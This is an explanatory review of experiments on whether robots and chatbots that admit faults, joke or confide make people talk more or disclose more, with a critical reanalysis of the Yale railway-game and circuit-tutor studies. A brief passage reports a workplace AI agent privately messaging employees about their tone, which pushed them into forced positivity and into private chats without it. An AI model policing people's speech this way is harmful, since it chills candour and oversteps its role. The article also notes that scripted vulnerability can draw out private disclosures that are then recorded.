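# Do Robots That Show Vulnerability Make People More Open? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Design

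## What counts as vulnerability in a machine and openness in a person

Robots, chatbots and voice assistants make statements about themselves as well as about their tasks. A machine may apologise for a wrong answer, warn that it is unsure, or say it had a bad day. Since the late 1990s, researchers have run experiments, many of them in the field of human-robot interaction, to test whether people talk more, trust more or confide more when a machine presents itself as weak in some way. Some researchers found that people do, while others found no effect or the reverse.

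Anyone who builds an AI system that people talk with decides what it will tell them about itself, even if only by leaving this to chance. A tutoring program works badly if pupils hide their confusion from it, so a teacher might welcome a few scripted lines that got them talking. The same lines could also lead people to reveal private matters they would have been wiser to keep to themselves. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already use conversational systems for emotional support and companionship.

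Some of the disagreement among the experiments probably comes from the words "vulnerability" and "openness." Each covers several different things, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one of them for a finding about another.

### Kinds of display

A machine displays vulnerability when its words or behaviour present it as fallible, unsure, hurt or in need, whether or not it is. It can admit a mistake, as when a chatbot tells a user that the train time it gave earlier was wrong. It can say that it is unsure of an answer before anyone relies on that answer. It can confide a feeling such as worry or loneliness. It can tell a personal story about something that happened to it, with or without describing feelings. It can also ask the person for help.

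These displays differ in how people can check them. A log can show whether the chatbot gave the wrong train time, and a record of past answers can show whether its stated doubt is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is wrong. Anyone can see that a robot stuck at a kerb needs a push, but no log can establish whether a robot is lonely. A builder who treats all of these displays as "showing vulnerability" may use evidence about loneliness to justify a line about error rates or, worse, do the reverse.

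A machine's report of a fault or limit counts as vulnerability here only if the wording presents the machine as suffering from it or as likely to go wrong because of it. In *Tell Me More*, Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues (2016) had a small desktop robot guide high-school students through building an electronic circuit, and they wrote two versions of each remark the robot made about itself. One version was "My memory module was cleared at 9:00 AM." The other was "They reset my memory this morning, so my day has been a little rough." Both report the same event, but only the second counts as vulnerability, because it presents routine maintenance as something other people did to the robot and adds that the robot is worse off for it.

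Not all of the pairs are that closely matched. "I sometimes worry I will run out of memory" is paired with "My memory module is 2 kilobytes", which also reveals a severe limit to anyone who knows how little memory that is. "Sometimes I get lonely. I don't have many friends" is paired with a remark about computer architecture, so the two versions differ in topic and warmth as much as in weakness. Martelaro and colleagues checked that students remembered the lines but never asked whether the robot seemed vulnerable, and they acknowledge that the lines may have worked through emotional expressiveness instead. They also suggest that a robot in need of help might seem more vulnerable than one that talks about itself. Their students wired components directly onto the robot's body, so the robot may have seemed somewhat vulnerable in both versions.

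### Whose vulnerability?

A robot can be vulnerable without showing it. In *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hannibal and Weiss (2022) object to equating a robot's vulnerability with scripted self-disclosure (telling someone something personal about oneself). They argue that such scripts imitate human weaknesses even though robots have their own. The scripts also treat vulnerability as a property of a sentence, while Hannibal and Weiss see it as arising from a situation and changing during the encounter.

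Researchers interviewed eight robotics specialists about robots' own weaknesses and sorted the answers into 13 categories under four themes. The embodiment theme includes worn parts, failing sensors and hacking. The processing theme includes misreading the surroundings, learning the wrong thing and deciding on partial information. The people theme includes people who block a robot's path, misjudge what it can perceive or kick it. The setting theme includes corridors too narrow to drive through and problems that appear only after months. The circuit tutor's resets, small memory and need for debugging match weaknesses in these categories, but its loneliness does not.

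Two of the specialists objected to the word "vulnerability". One thought it implied volition or intention. Birgit Graf, who works on service robots, called vulnerability an attribute "that's so human" and preferred to speak of situations in which a robot could run into problems. The objection to the word seems fair, but there is still a practical difference between being at risk and expressing vulnerability. Passers-by can kick a robot that says nothing about it, and a robot in perfect order can play a recording about its worries.

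Most research on trust uses "vulnerability" in a different sense, to mean the exposure of a person who relies on someone or something and has something important to lose. This usage goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". The party who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to the one trusting, and accepts the exposure whether or not they can monitor or control the other.

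The definition separates trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. The employee risks nothing, so they don't need trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring it.

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that one party perceives in another:

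- ability, the skills that count in some specific domain;
- integrity, adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable;
- benevolence, a wish to do the trusting party good, apart from any selfish motive.

Their example is a worker deciding whether to tell a mentor about mistakes. Even a brilliant and scrupulous mentor who felt no attachment to the worker might use the information for the company's good at the worker's expense. Willingness to confess therefore depends heavily on the mentor's perceived benevolence. It helps to divide trust in machines along the same lines. Performance trust is confidence that a machine will do its task correctly, and it depends on the machine's ability. Interpersonal trust is confidence in another party's goodwill and integrity, apart from its skill. An admitted mistake could plausibly lower performance trust while raising interpersonal trust,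 and a questionnaire that averages everything into one score might then show no change.

Mayer and colleagues treat the three qualities as grounds for trust rather than trust itself. A person who rates a robot as competent, principled and kind on a questionnaire has not yet risked anything on it. Their definition also applies only when the truster sees the other party as acting with volition, and people differ on whether a talking machine does.

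A single experiment can involve both senses of vulnerability. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorted about a decade of trust studies by what made the person vulnerable. In some studies, the person relied on a robot of unknown competence. In others, the robot asked for personal information without making clear how it would be used. In the rest, people staked money in an economic game or stood close to a large, heavy robot. McKenna and colleagues put the circuit tutor among the studies of personal information because it asked students questions such as "Do you ever worry about not doing well?" Its designers had set out to study a vulnerable robot, but the meta-analysis counts their experiment as a study of vulnerable students. Both descriptions are accurate, and a literature search for "vulnerability" will return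 both kinds of study mixed together.

### Three outcomes that go by the name of openness

Openness can mean that people talk more with one another, confide in the machine, or admit errors and difficulties.

Researchers can measure conversation among people by timing each person's speech, counting remarks, and noting who addresses whom. These measures are hard to fake and easy to compare, but they don't capture what people say. A group that chats about lunch for four minutes scores higher than one that discusses a serious problem for thirty seconds.

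Self-disclosure is harder to measure because it varies in both breadth (how many topics) and depth (how intimate). *Social Robots as Communication Partners to Support Emotional Well-Being* (Laban, 2023) reviews the available instruments and concludes that no single one is enough. Length is the easiest to measure, and earlier studies linked higher word counts to greater self-disclosure, but a longer account isn't necessarily more intimate. Acoustic features such as pitch and intensity give clues to a speaker's emotional state but not to the breadth or depth of what the speaker reveals. Questionnaires are easy to hand out, but people misjudge their own behaviour. Independent raters can judge depth more directly, but this takes a lot of labour and the raters have their own biases.

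Kwok and colleagues give a recent example of a depth scale. The lowest level is small talk that discloses nothing, such as a plan to buy a latte. The next levels are, in order, public facts about oneself, preferences, and matters of personal meaning, such as doubt over whether one really wants a promotion. The highest level is emotional vulnerability, and their example describes feeling one's chest tighten before pressing send and feeling like a fraud. They used a language model to do the rating, which removes most of the labour but makes the results depend on how well the model's ratings match people's.

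Two measures of disclosure can give different results. In the circuit-tutor experiment, students did not rate themselves as disclosing more to the robot that confided, but when Martelaro and colleagues coded the transcripts, they found personal, emotional disclosures from 16 students with that robot and 9 with the factual one. The self-rating used two items, about revealing things unintentionally and failing to control what one said, so a student who deliberately told the robot about exam stress would have scored low on both.

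Admissions of error are an ambiguous measure of openness. If a team reports more mistakes after working with a machine that admits errors, its members may have become more candid, or they may have made more mistakes. Telling these apart requires a count of the actual errors from a source other than the people who made them. It also matters who hears the admission, because telling a chatbot about a botched calculation is different from telling a supervisor.

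A positive result on one of the three outcomes doesn't establish the others, though it is a reason to test them. Colleagues might talk more among themselves while nobody confides in the robot at the table. Someone might tell a chatbot about their debts every night without becoming more open with other people, or confide every private worry to it and still hide a spreadsheet error at work.

### What researchers carried over from the study of people

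The idea that a machine's vulnerability might make people more open comes largely from research on human relationships. In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which describes how relationships develop as people disclose more about themselves, on more topics and in more depth. Acquaintances start with superficial information and gradually move to private matters. The circuit tutor's script followed a similar progression, but moved from a rough morning to a shortage of friends in about 15 minutes, which is faster than people usually do.

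People also tend to answer a disclosure with one of similar depth, which psychologists call reciprocity. According to Laban, each partner gauges how much the other has revealed and on how many topics, and keeps adjusting their own disclosures until the two roughly balance. If they do not reach a balance, the exchange can feel invasive or uncomfortable, and the relationship may suffer. A robot's confession might therefore prompt a person to confess something in return, or it might make them feel pressed to do so when they do not want to, and they may answer curtly instead.

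Disclosure is also linked to liking. *Self-disclosure and liking* (Collins and Miller, 1994) pooled the research on this link and found three separate effects: people who disclose intimate things tend to be liked more than people who disclose less, people disclose more to those they already like, and people come to like others because they have disclosed to them. The effects on liking were stronger in studies that varied how intimate a disclosure was than in studies that varied how much people disclosed. So if people who confide in a robot also report liking it, their own confiding may have caused the liking, and the robot's lines may have had little to do with it. People may also like a robot that confides in them without confiding in it themselves.

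Researchers can also deliberately create closeness between strangers. Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) developed the Fast Friends Procedure in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*. The experimenters pair students who do not know each other and give each pair an envelope with an instruction sheet and three sets of paper slips. One partner reads a slip aloud, both answer the question or carry out the task on it, and then the other partner reads the next. The slips become more intimate within each set and from one set to the next. Every 15 minutes, the experimenter tells everyone to move on to the next set, so even slow pairs reach some of the most personal questions. At the end, the partners separate and each fills in a questionnaire about how close they feel.

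Aron and colleagues compared pairs who did the Fast Friends tasks with pairs whose slips called only for small talk. On a seven-point measure of closeness, the Fast Friends pairs averaged 4.06 and the small-talk pairs 3.25, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Follow-up experiments found no significant effect from matching partners so that they did not disagree on important attitudes, telling them to expect to like each other, or making closeness an explicit goal. The effect seems to come from the tasks. They produce a temporary feeling of closeness, which Aron and colleagues are careful not to call a relationship.

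The procedure appeals to anyone designing a conversation with a machine, and Laban mentions an experiment that used a chatbot to ask people the procedure's 36 questions. But it combines personal content, rising intimacy and strict turn-taking, so comparing it with small talk doesn't show which of them matters. Both partners also answer questions written on slips rather than volunteering anything. If a robot confides something and then asks a question, the person might give a personal answer only because it asked. A fair test therefore needs a second robot that asks the same questions but confides nothing, which is how Martelaro and colleagues designed their experiment.

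The last borrowed concept, psychological safety, applies to groups. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a belief shared by team members that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". The website Psych Safety, in its digest of the paper, describes it as confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. The digest distinguishes this from permissiveness and from closeness, which can suppress disagreement.

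Edmondson studied 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which accounted for the link between safety and performance. Team efficacy, the members' confidence in their own competence, was not associated with learning once the analysis took safety into account. These are associations within a single company, so they cannot prove that raising safety would raise learning. Psychological safety is also a belief shared by a group, so the concept fits a robot that joins a team fairly well, but fits a lone person typing to a chatbot only by analogy.

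In all these findings, disclosure is risky for the speaker. A listener may think less of them, repeat what they said, or use it, as the unattached mentor might. If the listener confides nothing in return, only the speaker is exposed. Because of these risks, sharing damaging information about oneself can plausibly serve as evidence that the speaker expects to be treated well, and perhaps that they will treat the listener well too.

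A scripted robot risks nothing itself when it displays vulnerability. If a student laughed at the circuit tutor for saying it was lonely, the tutor lost no standing and felt no distress. The company that makes a robot may lose customers if the robot admits errors, but a line about loneliness exposes no fault in the product.

People who confide in a robot can still be taking a risk, even when they don't feel that they are. Some students who talked with the confiding tutor said they trusted it because it had no reason to judge them, gossip or pass anything on. But the researchers recorded and transcribed every session of the study, which the students had consented to join.

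## A robot that admits faults in a team: whether people talk more to each other

The best-known evidence that a machine's vulnerability can change how people treat one another comes from a railway game at Yale University. A robot in the game admitted faults, and two articles report mainly on how the people then behaved with each other. *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018) examined how players behaved after somebody made a mistake. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the players talked and to whom.

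### The railway game

Three people sat facing each other and a NAO, a small humanoid robot that the researchers called Echo. Each of the four players used a tablet to build one section of a railway line by dragging eight pieces of track into place, with five seconds for each piece. The team won a round only if all four sections worked. Afterward, each player privately saw whether their own section had worked, and then everyone saw the team's result. When the team lost, everyone knew that someone had failed, but only the player who had failed knew who it was. That player could own up or keep quiet during a 15-second pause.

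The researchers decided in advance who would fail. When it was a player's turn to fail, the software greyed out pieces of track that the player needed. Every player, including the robot, failed twice, so every team won 22 of its 30 rounds. The experimenter also tried to make mistakes embarrassing by telling players that children found the game easy and pointing to a board of high scores that no team could reach. Most players somewhat suspected that the game was rigged. According to Sebo and colleagues, they stayed invested anyway, discussing strategy and trying to find out who had failed. Traeger and colleagues write that players felt responsible for their failures, which is hard to reconcile with those suspicions.

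The two scripts differed only in what the robot said at the end of a round. Anything it said at the start or in the middle was the same in both. After one win, the neutral robot said "We have completed 14 rounds successfully in 18 minutes" and gave the number of rounds remaining. After the same win, the vulnerable robot told a joke about a train that chews gum (a "chew, chew train"). When the robot's mistake had lost a round, the neutral robot reported an error and noted that at least one of the 32 pieces was in the wrong place, without saying whose mistake it was. The vulnerable robot said "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round" and added that robots make mistakes too. At other times, the vulnerable robot admitted self-doubt ("I sometimes doubt my abilities") or recalled that its soccer team "went undefeated in the 2014 season". The remarks were about the same length in both scripts.

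### What players did after a mistake

Sebo and colleagues analysed 35 teams, 18 with the vulnerable robot and 17 with the neutral one. About half of the people they recruited were attending a summer programme for older high school students. Two coders watched video of the eight lost rounds and noted whether each player did certain things at least once.

Players who had failed explained their mistake 71% of the time with the vulnerable robot and 51% with the neutral one. Their teammates consoled them, with remarks such as "it's ok", in 20% of cases compared with 13%, and players laughed together in 31% compared with 19%. Players who had failed also looked at the vulnerable robot more often (84% compared with 65%). Players answered its closing remark twice as often (18% compared with 9%), though not always kindly; one example is "It's your fault!"

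But players admitted failure equally often with both robots, 87% of the time. This is the most important result for judging whether a machine's confession makes people more candid. Sebo and colleagues based the experiment partly on Edmondson's argument that people who hear a colleague admit a mistake will remember it and find their own mistakes easier to raise. The railway game closely reproduces that situation, yet the robot's admissions didn't lead people to admit failure more often. There may have been little room for an increase, since players confessed nearly every time even with a robot that admitted nothing. The stakes were probably too low to show whether a confessing robot helps when admitting a mistake is hard.

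People can explain a mistake without admitting fault. The article's examples are "The game disabled the piece I needed!" and a player's complaint about not having the right pieces. Both are true, because the software had removed the pieces, but they are also excuses. Someone who blames the tablet has exposed very little of themselves, though a team that discusses why things went wrong may well learn faster than one that doesn't.

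Some of the extra consolation may have gone to the robot rather than to other people. The robot caused two of the eight lost rounds, and only the vulnerable robot admitted it. One of its lines was "I feel bad letting you all down", and the natural reply is "it's ok". Sebo and colleagues present consolation as happening among the human players, but they don't report the robot's failures separately.

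After the game, players also filled in Edmondson's questionnaire on psychological safety. The averages were 5.62 and 5.53 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire suits established workplace teams better than strangers who have just met. They may be right, but the three coded behaviours are then the only evidence for the claim about trust within the team.

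Those three results are statistically fragile. Sebo and colleagues tested 16 behaviours among the human players, and the three that differed had p-values of 0.039, 0.039 and 0.041. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the robot's script had no effect.) Across 16 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone produces 0.8 "significant" results on average. If the behaviours were independent of each other, three or more would turn up by chance only about 4% of the time, so the pattern isn't obviously noise. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a group that laughs together probably also consoles more, and related behaviours tend to produce false positives in clusters. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003, far below all three p-values.

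The printed results also seem to contain an error. Explaining and consoling have the same odds ratio, 3.085, and the same p-value, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because their percentages are quite different. The raw percentages give odds ratios of about 2.4 for explaining and 1.7 for consoling, so the consoling figure is more likely to be the wrong one. That is only a guess, because the analysis adjusted for age, gender, extraversion and familiarity, and some other adjusted ratios in the same table differ even more from the raw ones. Without the consoling result, two significant results remain among 15 behaviours, and chance would produce at least that many about 17% of the time, again assuming independence.

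On their own, the 2018 results are stronger evidence that the vulnerable robot drew people's attention to itself than that it changed how they treated each other. The p-values were 0.008 for looking at the robot and 0.001 for answering it.

### How much they talked

Traeger and colleagues measured speech throughout the game and reported on 51 groups, or 153 people. Their experiment had a third condition, in which the robot said nothing at the end of a round. This was valuable because the neutral robot may itself have affected how much people talked. Some players in 2018 had complained that its running tallies stressed them out or sounded judgmental. If the tallies had made people talk less, groups with the vulnerable robot would have talked more by comparison, even if its vulnerability had no effect.

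| Measure | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot | Silent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average talking time per person | 254 s | 124 s | 120 s |
| Talk to other people, all groups combined | 178 min | 83 min | 83 min |
| Talk to the robot, all groups combined | 24 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Unevenness of talking time within a group | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Unevenness between a speaker's two partners | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

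People talked about as much with the neutral robot as with the silent one, so there is no sign that the tallies suppressed conversation. They talked twice as much with the vulnerable robot, and most of the additional talk was to other people. The 30 rounds were scheduled to take 27.5 minutes, so each person spoke for about 15% of the time with the vulnerable robot, compared with about 8% with the other two.

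The effect is large: the gap between the vulnerable and neutral conditions (129 seconds), divided by the typical spread among individuals (142 seconds), gives a standardised difference of about 0.9. Against the silent robot it is about 0.8. But the three people in a group don't provide independent evidence, since one talkative player gets the other two talking. With roughly 17 groups per condition, a 95% interval around 0.9 would run from about 0.5 to 1.3 if groupmates' talking times were unrelated, and from about 0.2 to 1.6 if they were perfectly correlated. The actual interval lies somewhere between these. Traeger and colleagues used a model that accounts for shared groups, and the difference from the neutral robot remained clear (p = 0.001). So the direction of the effect looks fairly secure within this experiment, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

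Individuals' talking time also varied far more with the vulnerable robot (standard deviation 184 seconds) than with the neutral one (79 seconds). A few very talkative groups may account for much of the average, so a vulnerable robot may not double conversation in every team.

The difference in talking time between the vulnerable and neutral conditions grew by about 0.13 seconds per person each round. If the growth was steady, the difference was about 2.4 seconds in the first round and 6.2 in the last. The growth came from replies to other people, not from new remarks or talk addressed to the robot. It is some evidence against the idea that the vulnerable script merely amused people at first, because the difference should then have shrunk as the jokes became less funny. However, the evidence for growth is weaker than the evidence for more talk overall (p = 0.03), and talk did not grow significantly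 faster with the vulnerable robot than with the silent one.

### Whether they shared the conversation more evenly

Traeger and colleagues used two measures of equality. The first compares each person's share of the group's talk with an equal share:

$$E_{TT,i} = c\left|\frac{\tau_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tau_j}-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is how long person $i$ spoke, $n$ is the number of people (three), and $c$ is a constant that makes the score run from 0 to 1 (3/2 for three people). Someone who does exactly a third of the talking scores 0, and someone who does all of it scores 1. Someone who does half of it scores 1.5 × (1/2 − 1/3), or 0.25. Higher scores mean less equality, although Traeger and colleagues call the measure "equality in talking time".

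People shared the conversation more evenly when the robot spoke at the end of each round, and it made no difference whether it apologised or read out statistics. Unevenness averaged 0.14 with each of the talking robots and 0.25 with the silent one.

The other measure looks at how each person divided their speech between their two human partners, $j$ and $k$:

$$E_{TP,i} = \frac{|\tau(i,j)-\tau(i,k)|}{\tau(i,j)+\tau(i,k)}$$

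Someone who spoke to one partner for 40 seconds and the other for 20 would score 20/60, or 0.33. People with the vulnerable robot averaged 0.38, which was significantly more even than the 0.57 with the silent robot but not significantly different from the 0.43 with the neutral one. The difference from the silent robot may be partly an artefact of how much people talked. A person who makes a single remark, to one partner, during the whole game scores 1, the maximum. People who talk more have more chances to balance their time between partners, so a robot that only made people talk more would also tend to lower the score.

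In their abstract, Traeger and colleagues write that groups with the vulnerable robot distributed their conversation "somewhat more equally" than control groups with a neutral or silent robot. Neither measure supports the comparison with the neutral robot. Scientific American nevertheless reported that people with vulnerable robots divided their conversation more equally, without separating the two control conditions. *The Hidden Influence of Robots* (Semerdzhiev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, repeats the claim for both the neutral and the silent robot. The experiment gives no evidence that a robot that admits faults helps quieter team members get a fair hearing more than one that recites statistics.

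In their written comments, more players described their group as positive or fun with the vulnerable robot than with either of the other robots. They were no more likely to call the group supportive, the coded description closest to psychological safety. They seem to have had a better time without feeling noticeably safer.

### One experiment or two?

The 2018 and 2020 articles may share many of the same participants. Traeger and colleagues describe the 2018 work as a limited version of the same paradigm, but they don't state in the main text whether their 51 groups include the earlier 35. The totals are consistent with overlap, since adding 16 new groups with a silent robot to the earlier 35 would make 51. Both articles also use the same game, the same robot and some of the same lines. Until someone confirms that the groups are separate, it's safer to treat the two articles as different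 measurements of one experiment.

As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Traeger and colleagues have posted their data and analysis code, so others can check the calculations, but the videos are not public. Anyone who wanted to rate what people talked about would need new recordings.

### Which part of the script got people talking?

Traeger and colleagues conclude that the nature of the robot's speech changed the conversation, "specifically, speech that is vulnerable". The claim that the nature of the speech mattered is well supported, because a robot that spoke just as often about statistics had no such effect on how much people talked. But the study's design can't show that vulnerability in particular made the difference.

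The vulnerable script mixed confessions with personal stories and jokes, and every group with that script heard all three. Sebo and colleagues grouped them because they regard a joke as a social gamble and a personal story as revealing something about the teller. But one of the stories, about an undefeated soccer season, is a boast. Traeger and colleagues had 210 online judges compare pairs of lines and choose the more vulnerable one. The judges chose the intended line nearly three times as often as the alternative, a line about rounds and percentages, which confirms that the scripts as a whole differed in vulnerability.

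The 2018 players also used seven-point scales to rate what they had heard. The scripts differed most on personal stories (6.4 against 1.7), followed by self-disclosure (5.2 against 2.3) and humour (6.2 against 3.6). If people responded to what stood out most, the imaginary soccer career could explain their response at least as well as the apologies.

The scripts also differed in ways unrelated to vulnerability. The vulnerable robot said "Awesome!" and "Nice job", and told the team it could win again. It also admitted to being better with numbers than with shapes, then asked whether the others were the same, a question that could start a conversation. The neutral robot's quoted lines contain no praise or questions. Players in 2018 who wrote about the vulnerable robot's remarks praised them for being funny, being positive and breaking the silence. None of the comments that Sebo and colleagues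 quote mentions the robot's admissions of error.

Separating the effects of these behaviours would take an experiment with one robot that only apologises, another that only jokes, and a third that is warm and asks questions but confesses nothing. A simpler test could use the existing recordings. Each player failed once in rounds 8 to 17 and again in rounds 18 to 27, so some people may have failed before the robot first admitted a mistake and others afterwards. If the admissions caused the difference, people should have explained and consoled more after hearing one. Sebo and colleagues don't report this comparison.

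Traeger and colleagues did not rate how personal any remark was, so their experiment shows how much people talked but reveals little about self-disclosure. Their examples of coded speech, the comment "Alright, we need to beat the top team" and the reply "We can do it!", disclose nothing about the speakers. The experiment also can't show whether more conversation makes a team better at its work, because the software fixed every team's score at 22 out of 30.

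### Other machines in human conversations

We can't tell from other studies which element mattered, but they give some idea of how easily a machine changes the way people talk to each other, and how often it does so without showing weakness.

A robot that only watches may have very little effect on how openly people talk. Researchers had an interviewer ask 44 strangers 12 personal questions, ranging from their hobbies to a time when they felt pressured into something shameful. For some, a hidden experimenter made a NAO robot turn its head towards whoever was speaking. For others, the NAO sat still or a stuffed toy robot took its place. People felt that the attentive robot was listening, but a rater found their answers no more or less intimate. This fits the view that a robot has to speak to affect what people say, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had only 13 to 16 people, and the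 average ratings were all close to 2 on a four-point scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The study also did not include a conversation without a real or toy robot for comparison.

In some settings, a robot can affect how people interact without admitting faults. Rifinski, Erel and colleagues (2020), in *Human-human-robot interaction*, reported that people in a conversation judged each other more favorably when a robotic object responded with gestures. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) reports that a robot can make a superior less dominant.

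Semerdzhiev's experiment comes closer to the Yale design because it compared two ways of speaking. Twenty pairs of students spent 12 minutes brainstorming improvements to campus life with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose lines came from a language model. With half of the pairs, the robot was supportive and praised ideas before adding to them. With the others, it was assertive and told people what to consider. Pairs in the two conditions did not differ in how evenly the partners talked or how close they felt as a group. But pairs with the supportive robot did more exploratory talk, education researchers' term for giving reasons and building on each other's ideas (p = 0.023).

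This was the only positive result among three kinds of talk in a small student project, and the supportive robot also spoke more slowly and softly. Still, it suggests that a robot's warmth can improve the quality of a conversation even when the robot confesses nothing. The Yale researchers did not measure conversation quality. Semerdzhiev also interviewed the participants, and some with each style of robot said they had held back personal matters because it was there. One had avoided them "on purpose". Every pair had a talking robot, so the study can't show how much they would have shared without it, but these accounts count against the hope that a friendly robot's presence makes people more open.

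A robot's support can also reduce the support people give each other. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes 39 groups, each with two insiders and one outsider, in which a robot either did or did not offer encouragement such as "good idea Salim". The robot's support encouraged the outsider to contribute, but it made the two insiders less supportive. At Yale, people with the vulnerable robot consoled each other more often, if that result is real. Teammates could therefore support each other more or less depending on what the robot says and who is in the group, and a designer who measures only speaking time would not detect a drop in support.

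A machine in the workplace may also make people say less. In interviews for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), employees described an AI agent that took part in their team's group chat. It was sometimes useful, and once found a design document that had been lost in an old thread. It also sent people private messages about their tone. One employee felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid these messages, and another suspected that the team was using the chat less. Some set up private chats without the agent, either to discuss sensitive subjects such as hiring or to have a space of their own. These are recollections with no comparison group, but it is easy to believe that people speak less freely in front of something that assesses how they speak. An agent that occasionally apologised for its own errors might seem less like a supervisor, but it would still be reading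 the chat.

A machine can also help people open up to each other by structuring their conversation. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of a chatbot based on the 36 increasingly personal questions of the Fast Friends Procedure. The first version only asked the questions. The second also offered choices, gave reasons and used a warm tone, to make answering feel voluntary and manageable. The third did all this and also prompted each partner to respond to what the other had said, for example by acknowledging it or offering encouragement.

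Both supportive versions led to deeper disclosure than the questions alone. Only the version that coached the listener reliably led partners to support each other and made them feel closer. This fits research on human relationships showing that the effect of a confession on two people depends heavily on how the listener responds. Each version was tested with about a dozen couples, so the differences need to be replicated, and people who already love each other may respond to such prompts more readily than strangers or colleagues would.

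Jiang and colleagues measured how deeply people disclosed and how their partners responded, which the railway game study did not. They got their results with a chatbot that did not talk about any troubles of its own. One that did might have worked better or worse, and adding a fourth group of couples would have been enough to test this.

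## A machine that confides: whether people confide in return

The Yale players spoke mostly to each other, and nobody rated how personal their remarks were. Whether a machine's disclosure prompts people to share something private in return is a separate question with a longer history. The expectation that it does comes from how people reciprocate each other's disclosures. An early experiment with desktop computers supported this expectation, but an experiment with a robot arm, published in August 2026, found the opposite.

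### Computers that disclosed their specifications

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied how computers could get intimate information from consumers. In the first of two experiments, the sequence of the exchange affected how likely people were to reveal it, and so did reciprocity, meaning that the computer offered information of its own. According to Ling and Björling (2020), in *Sharing Stress With a Robot*, the reciprocating computer stated a fact about its own hardware before each question, such as that its processor could reach 266 MHz. People gave it longer and more intimate answers than they gave a computer that disclosed nothing, and they liked it more. In the second experiment, Moon found that an intimate exchange could also affect how consumers behaved in later interactions.

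A statement about processor speed expresses no feeling and, on its own, no weakness. If such statements were enough to get people to disclose, reciprocity with machines may depend more on taking turns sharing information than on any display of vulnerability. That would complicate several later experiments, which use technical facts as their neutral condition. If facts also prompt people to disclose, those experiments have no neutral control and will tend to find small differences or none.

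Lee, Yamashita, Huang and Fu (2020) later studied people who used a chatbot repeatedly over several weeks. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in that study felt more intimacy toward the chatbot over time when it disclosed personal matters, but not when it only described itself. Both experiments predate the chatbots that many people now use every day, so we can't safely infer from either how people would respond to a confiding machine today.

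### The circuit tutor

Martelaro and colleagues had a robot circuit tutor express feelings instead of describing its specifications. Pamela Hinds, one of the researchers, had co-written *Colleague vs. tool* (Siino, Chung and Hinds, 2008), in which a robot's vulnerable statements about itself made it more likable and influenced trust. The new study tested whether such statements would also lead students to disclose more.

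The 61 students, aged 14 to 18, each worked with one of four versions of the tutor, which spoke either the vulnerable lines or the factual ones and had either an expressive or a still body. The expressive tutor frowned, smiled, moved its arms and glowed in different colours, while the still one kept a slight smile and a steady white light whatever the student said. A hidden operator in another room triggered each recorded line, mainly because speech recognition was too unreliable to time the replies. Every version asked the same five personal questions and followed each with a request to hear more.

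Students gave the vulnerable tutor an average of 6.1 out of 7 for trust and the factual one 5.4 (p = 0.03). These averages cover only three of the ten questions on the original trust scale, which showed no significant difference as a whole. Martelaro and colleagues dropped the other seven because students had given nearly top marks on them, which left no room for a difference. The remaining three asked whether the robot was technically competent, virtuous, and warm and caring. The reason for the cut is sensible, but they chose the questions after seeing the scores, which makes the p-value weaker evidence than it looks. They also don't report the three answers separately, so the gain may have come mostly from the question about warmth.

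The vulnerable tutor also scored higher on companionship, 5.51 against 4.87 (p = 0.03), which students rated by judging how well words such as "loving", "warm" and "kind" described it. The link between vulnerability and companionship shrank once the analysis included trust, so Martelaro and colleagues conclude that vulnerability raised trust, which in turn raised companionship. But the link could also have shrunk because the two scales overlap, since someone who thinks a robot is warm will give it a high score on both.

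The tutor's body language seemed to matter more for students' disclosure than its confessions did. Students rated their own disclosure at 3.45 on average with the expressive tutor and 2.57 with the still one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The confessions did not significantly raise these ratings either.

The main evidence that students confided in return comes from the transcripts, in which 16 of the 31 students with the vulnerable tutor (52%) made disclosures, compared with 9 of the 30 with the factual one (30%). Martelaro and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.12, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The 95% interval runs from 3 percentage points fewer students disclosing to 43 points more, so the data are compatible with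 both a large effect and none. If the true gap is 22 points, an experiment would need roughly 80 students with each tutor to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The coding may also have favoured the hypothesis, because the robot's lines reveal which tutor a student had, and Martelaro and colleagues don't mention hiding those lines from the coders.

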